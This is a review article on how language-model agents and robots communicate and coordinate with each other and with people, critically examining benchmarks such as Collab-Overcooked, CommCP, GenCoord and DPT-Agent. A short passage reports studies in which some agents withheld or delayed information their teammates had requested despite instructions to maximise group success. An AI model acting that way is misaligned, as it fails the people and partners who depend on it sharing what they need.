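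The evidence that a leader saves time is weaker than Guo and colleagues suggest. They mention gains of up to 30% in their introduction, but the largest gain from simply appointing a leader is about 10%, for the GPT-3.5 team. They call that result statistically significant, but with a t-statistic of 1.71 and 38 degrees of freedom, it passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The GPT-4 team's improvement could easily be due to chance.

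The researchers also let language models redesign the teams. After each job, one model reviewed the record and criticised each agent, and another used the review to write new instructions. In one resulting prompt, Agent 1 was the coordinator, Agent 2 was to report only when it had finished a task or run into trouble, and Agent 3 was to help when asked and avoid repetitive questions. With the revised structures, the GPT-3.5 team worked faster but communicated slightly more. The other two teams communicated less, and their gains in speed weren't significant.

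Stronger models still send redundant messages. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) studied the effect of giving coding agents a tool for messaging each other. Under minimal guidance, the strongest of the three models, Sol, wrote 3.4 times as much text as the weakest, Luna. The tool made no clear difference to the results of the two stronger models and lowered Luna's by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's outcome anyway.

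### Asking for help in a divided kitchen

The two agents in *Collab-Overcooked*, Alice and Bob, must communicate to complete their tasks. Both can see the whole kitchen, but only Bob has the recipe, so Alice has to learn the plan from him. Alice has the ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender, while Bob has the pot, the oven and the delivery point, and they can pass things only across a counter. The 30 tasks fall into six levels, which require at least 2, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 17 collaborative actions. A pair fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the shortest possible time.

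The benchmark scores each request and each response by whether it moves the job forward. For each task, the researchers wrote out the efficient sequences of actions. A cook's progress score is

$$\text{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D}{m + \beta^2 n}$$

where $m$ is the number of actions in the reference sequence, $n$ is the number the cook has taken, $D$ is the number of reference actions it has completed in order, and $\beta$ is 0.95. If there are several valid sequences, the best match counts.

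Suppose Alice's sequence has five actions: pick up tofu, put it on the board, chop it, pick up the pieces, and place them on the counter. After the first three, her score is 0.74. If Bob asked her to pick up the chopped tofu, doing so would raise her score to 0.88, so his request counts as correct. Fetching an egg at his request would lower it to 0.66. The initiating score is the share of required collaborations in which Bob's request would raise her score, and the responding score is the share in which Alice's response raises it.

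Success fell steeply as the tasks grew longer. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the ten models.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 64 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

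Five pairs of people did almost perfectly at every level. Newer models would probably get further than these old ones, but the pattern of mistakes is still informative.

Most of the larger models were better at responding than at initiating, and the researchers conclude that asking for help is the main bottleneck. But the division of labour makes this gap likely, since Bob has to follow the recipe, see how far the pair have got and work out what Alice should do, while Alice mostly has to do as he says. The two scores also aren't independent, because a wrong request usually produces a wrong response.

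In the Level 3 tasks, models seemed to lose track of the recipe. They usually got the first request right, but later they asked for things too early or asked again for something Alice had already done. Splitting the recipe into single actions helped, but requests still got worse as the task went on. The decline largely disappeared when the researchers put the next action Bob needed at the top of the recipe, which is consistent with models tending to ask for whatever is listed first.

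Alice can sometimes correct a faulty request by working out what Bob wants. In one game, Bob asked her to cut a pumpkin but left out the step of putting it on the chopping board, and she added that step. In another, he made the same mistake with an eggplant. Alice understood what he wanted but copied his incomplete list of actions, so the request failed.

Agents seem to do best when they can both ask and answer. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on a tabletop puzzle in which each agent knew only some of the rules. With their strongest Llama 3.1 set-up, pairs in which both agents could provide and seek information succeeded most often, and pairs with mismatched abilities did worse.

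### Sending only what the robot is sure about

A wrong message can waste far more time than it takes to send. Suppose Alice thinks the phone is in the bathroom. Telling Bob saves him 10 steps if she is right and adds 10 if she is wrong. Sending the tip takes one step, so it is worthwhile only if she is more than 55% likely to be right.

In *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for this problem. Two robots explore a realistic 3D home, and each must answer three questions, such as "Where is the red bear cushion?" Each robot knows the other's questions. When a robot sees an object, a small language model (Llama 3 8B) judges whether the object is what the partner is looking for, is likely to be near it, or is irrelevant. The probability the model assigns to its answer serves as a confidence score.

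Language models are often overconfident, so the filter sets a cut-off for this score using conformal prediction. This method bases the cut-off on the model's scores for examples with known answers, in this case from 20 other homes. If the score passes, the robot sends a message with the object and its position, which makes the partner more likely to explore there. If no score passes, the robot sends nothing.

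The robots reached a success rate of 68% in half the time that a silent, rule-based pair needed to reach 65%. On average, they finished all their questions in 445 seconds, compared with 594. These two systems also explore differently, so the comparisons with other versions of CommCP say more about messages:

- Without the filter, the robots did about as well as robots that explored in a similar way but never communicated.
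- When they mentioned the same number of objects as CommCP but chose them at random, they also ended up with about the same success rate as the silent robots.
- With three robots, unfiltered messages lowered success early in the search.

The benefit therefore came from choosing what to send. Varying the message rate from one every four seconds to four per second changed how quickly the robots made progress but hardly affected the final success rate.

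The filter is so strict that it probably also blocks some correct sightings, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't measure how many. The cut-offs were higher than 60% of the calibration scores for possible targets and 82% of those for nearby clues. In its usual form, conformal prediction controls how often the right answer is among the answers it keeps. It doesn't guarantee that every correct sighting gets through or that the messages are true.

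### Sending the division of work

An agent can send a plan that its partner can carry out, instead of filtering conversation. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and otherwise make the table and hand that over.

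A sends B a message listing the steps A will take and the steps it wants B to take. B can accept, reject or propose a different division. Once the two plans fit together, they become a commitment that specifies what each agent owes the other. A program checks the agents' inventories, and B has to do its part only once it has received what A promised.

Zhu and colleagues trained a very small model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to use three message formats: a compact code, the same information spelled out in the JSON data format, and ordinary conversation.

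| Format | Tasks completed | Bytes sent | Tokens written | Median time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 128 of 128 | 76 | 79 | 2.3 s |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 303 | 268 | 7.1 s |
| Conversation | 128 of 128 | 1,061 | 266 | 7.1 s |

The compact code cut the data sent by 92.8% and the median time to agree by 68.2%. JSON messages contained the same commitments but took as long as conversation, so the time saved here came from writing less. Whole episodes, including the work itself, were 17.4% shorter with the compact code than with conversation.

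With a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agents completed 768 of 768 tasks with the code and 766 with conversation. The code reduced the average time to agree from 6.2 to 4.3 seconds. Because agents completed almost every task with either format, these tests show that commitments save time, but not that they make agents better partners. Committing to several steps at once improved results on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3% to 98.1%, and the agents made about a third fewer decisions.

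The protocol makes sure that agents do what they agreed to do, but this helps only if they have understood the task. With correct feedback from B about who should do the crafting, DeepSeek succeeded in 419 of 480 trials. When Zhu and colleagues replaced that feedback with a message giving the job to the wrong agent, the pairs failed all 480 trials, even though they fulfilled all 403 commitments they made and delivered the product every time.

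The tests also used two agents, a fixed list of skills, reliable messages and a world that didn't change. If someone in a home moved the planks halfway through a task, a long commitment might become a disadvantage.

### Too much talk or too little?

An agent that sends fewer messages may be leaving out chatter, or it may be withholding something its partner needs. The number of messages doesn't show which. In EnactToM, some agents didn't share the fact their team needed, and others used their few messages on minor facts. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a game in which there is no penalty for sending information and every agent is told to maximise the group's success. Some of the eight models tested still withheld or delayed information that their teammates had requested. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), agents worked in pairs, and each had part of a puzzle. They could have told each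 other everything, but most didn't.

Telling agents like these to talk less would probably make them worse. A fair test of a remedy would count both the useless messages agents send and the needed facts they fail to share. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) does something similar for workplace conversations, where agents must share what colleagues need without revealing secrets. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1.

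Asking first can reduce both problems. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and limited their messages to 64 tokens. The team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the other agent sent the code first. Asking did not help when the sender already knew the code, or when a more compact format let the whole manual fit into one message.

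Asking also works only if agents do it reliably. Gemma, a smaller model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its teams did slightly worse than teams that sent entries without asking.

Even a complete message can fail if the partner can't use it. Chu and Shen compressed a manual with 1,024 entries so that all of it reached the other agent. With limited reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer, or when the sender knew the code and sent only that entry.

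## What happens when the partner is a person?

Reading and answering messages takes effort for people too. Few of the experiments could measure that effort, because the agents mostly worked with programs. ProAgent cooked with human proxies, which are programs that stand in for people, and the people who rated CLIPS's puzzles did not play with it.

### Feeling understood without scoring more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people make burgers with a language-model agent in a real-time version of Overcooked. One version of the agent had a theory-of-mind module that used the person's behaviour to guess what they would do next, and the other did not. The researchers tested each version in four communication settings: both partners could send messages, only the agent could, only the person could, or neither could. They recruited 80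 people and got usable data from 68.

The module had no significant effect on the team's score, and teams scored lower when messages could go both ways.

When the agent had the module, people reported understanding it better and feeling better understood by it. Most participants thought that talking to the agent added to their burden.

In a pretest with a scripted partner, the agent had scored 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, so the module can help. A scripted partner can't adjust to the agent, so the agent has to do all the adjusting. A person who sees the agent fetching lettuce can cook the beef instead, which makes up for some of what the agent failed to infer. That may be why the advantage disappeared, although 68 people could also be too few to detect a modest gain.

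### What a slow answer costs

People playing Overcooked with an agent make about three moves a second, while a large language model can take several seconds to reply. The Hierarchical Language Agent, which Liu, Yu and colleagues presented in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, divides the work among three parts:

- A slow model, GPT-3.5, interprets requests. If the person has asked for chopped tomatoes and now says "one more", it works out that they want another chopped tomato. It also chats with the person and checks from time to time whether the agent has done what they asked.
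- A faster model, a compressed version of Llama 2 13B, chooses among 21 skills, such as chopping lettuce or putting out a fire.
- A scripted controller turns the skill into moves.

The fast model doesn't wait for the slow one. It starts from the person's own words and switches to the interpretation when that arrives. In situation $s$, the agent picks the skill $a$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(a \mid s) + \alpha V(a \mid s)$$

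where $P$ is the probability that the fast model gives the skill, and $V$ is a hand-set estimate of how much the skill helps the team score. The weight $\alpha$ is smaller while a request is outstanding, so the agent gives more weight to what the person wants.

Sixty volunteers, 15 in each of four kitchens, practised with three agents and then played one scored game with each. In the slow-only agent, GPT-3.5 both interpreted requests and chose the skills. In the fast-only agent, Llama 2 worked from the person's words without GPT-3.5. All three agents had the controller. The table shows the agents' average scores with people and their response times, which were measured separately.

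| Agent | Time to choose a skill | Time per move | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 80.9 | 33.0 | 102.4 | 60.8 |
| Fast only | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 92.5 | 57.7 | 103.8 | 71.2 |
| Full agent | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 114.4 | 100.3 | 130.3 | 117.2 |

The full agent scored 42% more than the fast-only agent and 67% more than the slow-only one, averaged over the kitchens. The slow-only agent used the same model as the full agent to interpret requests, but it scored lowest in every kitchen. Only 27% of its attempts to serve a dish were useful, compared with 100% for the full agent, partly because an action could become impossible while the model was still processing. The slow-only agent also lacked the formula that steers the full agent towards valuable skills, so delay isn't the only difference between them.

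Players preferred the full agent to the other two agents. They also rated the slow-only agent's communication below the fast-only agent's, even though the slow-only agent understood requests better. In their comments, they attributed the lower rating mainly to its delay in answering.

The human study doesn't isolate the benefit of interpreting requests, because the fast-only agent was also slower than the full agent and couldn't check whether it had finished a job. In a test without people, the fast-only agent kept making a soup after a single request, even when the soup was no longer on the order list.

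Liu and colleagues removed only the interpretation step in just one test, which used 30 prepared commands. The full agent succeeded on 26 of them and the version without interpretation on 22. Average completion times were also shorter with interpretation, but they count each failed command as 60 seconds. With failures excluded, both versions took about 13 seconds on commands that specified a quantity or hinted at a need. On ambiguous commands such as "chop 1 more", the full agent took about 14 seconds and the other version about 27. Interpretation therefore saved time on ambiguous commands and added almost none on the others, although each version succeeded on only six or seven ambiguous commands.

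### Inferring in the background

After their mutual theory-of-mind experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built DPT-Agent, described in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025). They tested versions with and without goal inference alongside human partners. A rule-based controller keeps the agent acting at all times. Meanwhile, a language model describes the person's likely habits and plans in writing, reviews the agent's own play, and sends the controller new rules as short pieces of code.

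In games with scripted partners, agents scored much higher when they didn't wait for the model to finish reasoning before acting. With the ReAct framework, o3-mini scored 7 points at its lowest reasoning effort, −10 at medium and −43 at high, because orders expired while it was reasoning. With DPT-Agent, it scored 51, 60 and 55 at the same three settings.

The human experiment used GPT-4o-mini and 71 university students, 68 of whom provided valid data. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, in random order. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the two rival frameworks the same kind of controller. The table shows average scores with standard errors.

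| Kitchen | ReAct | Reflexion | DPT-Agent without theory of mind | DPT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Counter Circuit (36 people) | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 111.5 ± 5.4 |
| New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) | 115.0 ± 9.3 | 119.7 ± 10.5 | 152.0 ± 8.1 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

The last two columns test inference. The researchers call the improvement significant, but it was only 8 or 9 points in each kitchen, less than one standard error of the difference if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Everyone played with both versions, so comparing each person's scores across the two might give a clearer answer, but the reported averages don't allow that. In the second kitchen, most of DPT-Agent's lead over its rivals came from parts of its design other than inference.

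The module's effect also depended on the language model. With scripted partners, it raised the average score for 10 of 17 models and lowered it for the other 7. DeepSeek-R1 gained about 18 points, and o3-mini at high effort lost about 11.

Participants also ranked the four agents, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. In the first kitchen, DPT-Agent earned 107 points for cooperation when it had the module and 86 when it didn't. In the second, the version without the module scored higher, both for cooperation (94 to 83) and for overall preference (95 to 89). The researchers suggest that people like partners who do more of the work, since this version did 62% of it in that kitchen and the full agent did 59%. That gap is about the size of the standard errors, so it is weak support for their explanation.

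Across this study and the 2024 experiment, the effect on the score was small or absent, and the effect on people's impressions was inconsistent. The benefit may be no clearer in conversation. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 people talk to chatbots about problems such as a job crisis and rank the replies from several versions of a model. Prompts and training meant to improve theory of mind had raised GPT-4o's scores on automated tests of emotional support, but the researchers conclude that such gains are often too small for users to notice.

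### Talking to CoELA

Communication helped people more in a household test. Zhang, Du and colleagues tested CoELA with eight people, who did the C-WAH chores by clicking on objects and typing in a chat box. Each person did ten trials, some alone and others with CoELA, CoELA with its messages turned off, or the planning program, which sent messages from templates.

Teams of a person and CoELA needed fewer steps when they could talk. Turning off messages had made little difference to teams of two CoELA agents, so the benefit seems to depend on having a person in the team. In one trial, the person described what they had already done and suggested a way to divide the search. CoELA replied with a plan that fitted the suggestion, and the two explored different parts of the home.

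After each trial with a partner, participants also rated the partner out of 7. Trust averaged 6.3 for CoELA with messages and 4.7 without them ($p = 0.0003$). The 80 trials were spread over four conditions, so each average comes from about 20 ratings by the same eight people. The gap of 1.6 points is large, but if the test treated those ratings as independent, it overstated the certainty. The researchers write that people cooperated better because they trusted the agent more, but messages could have improved trust and efficiency separately.

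These trials compared a version of CoELA that talked with one that didn't, and both could reason about the person. The trials therefore show that people benefit from hearing an agent's plans, but not that they benefit when the agent infers their plans.

Two-way messages lowered scores in the burger kitchen, probably because orders kept expiring while people dealt with the messages. In C-WAH, the score counts steps, so a person can spend a minute on a message and lose only the step it takes to send. People playing with the Hierarchical Language Agent could also avoid most of the delay by pausing the game to type or by speaking while they played.

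Partners can also discuss a plan before the game starts. In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-Based Convention* (Guan et al., 2024), a language model drew up a plan for dividing the work, and the person could comment on it before playing Overcooked-AI. With real people, this method scored 15% higher on average than the best earlier one. The agent has less to infer when the partners have agreed on a plan, at least while both follow it.

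### People adapt to the agent

People can make a poor agent look better than it is by adapting to it. If they take over the tasks it neglects, the team's scores with and without inference move closer together, but the people do more of the work. Studies of inference should therefore measure the person's workload as well as the team's score. In the DPT-Agent experiment, the agent's share of the work was no higher with the theory-of-mind module than without it, so there was no sign that people's adaptation was hiding a benefit of the module.

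A robot can also do worse when the person adapts to it. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study household robots that help without being asked. Earlier tests compared such a robot's actions with fixed records or models of what a person does. But a person may act differently once the robot has, say, put a mug on the table. Patel and Chernova had a language model play a person who reacts to the robot. Methods that had done well in the fixed tests did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. Their own method, GAP, did much better. However, the language model may react in ways that a real person wouldn't.

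### Changing goals midway

People also change their minds, which can mislead an agent that assumes the goal is fixed. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that its partner is making pasta or salad, and each action is four times as likely under the right recipe as under the wrong one. After three pasta actions, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of pasta. If the person then switches to salad, the robot needs three salad actions to return to even odds and a fourth to favour salad.

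The robot recovers sooner if it allows for a 10% chance that the person switches between one action and the next. Its confidence in pasta then reaches 95% instead of 98%, and after two salad actions it gives salad a probability of about 74%. However, it is also less certain about people who never switch.

Ghose and colleagues didn't test how their robot cook, BALI, handles such a switch. In *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that should follow changes in its operator's intent while fetching things, but they had not yet evaluated it.

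### Help that nobody asked for

Some robots act on what a person does instead of waiting for a request. In *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026), the robot considers helping whenever the person has changed something in the workspace. But one action can have several meanings. Someone who takes out a mug may want coffee or may be tidying the cupboard. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) proposes that the robot remember over many days what each user usually does and how it has helped them.

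Patel and Chernova measure the value of such help as

$$\Delta V - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta V$ is the added value of the goals that get done because of the robot, and $\Delta C$ is the change in total effort. Both are relative to what would have happened without the robot. The person's effort can include having to undo a mistake, having the robot in the way, or losing a job they would have liked to do themselves.

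Suppose a robot saves a person three steps by fetching the right object and adds two by fetching the wrong one. The robot should help if it is more than 40% likely to be right. If the person also finds each unrequested act as annoying as two extra steps, it should help only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Two people who behave identically could therefore want very different amounts of help from the same robot.

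Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learned their habits by watching over one that needed constant instructions. But people may still object to particular things a robot does on its own initiative, as happened when Ghose and colleagues tried BALI on a real robot arm with three members of their research group who hadn't worked on the project. One asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients. Another, who was making a salad, marked it as a mistake when the robot poured oil into the bowl.

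The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, and in that time a person could easily have poured the oil or said that they didn't want any.
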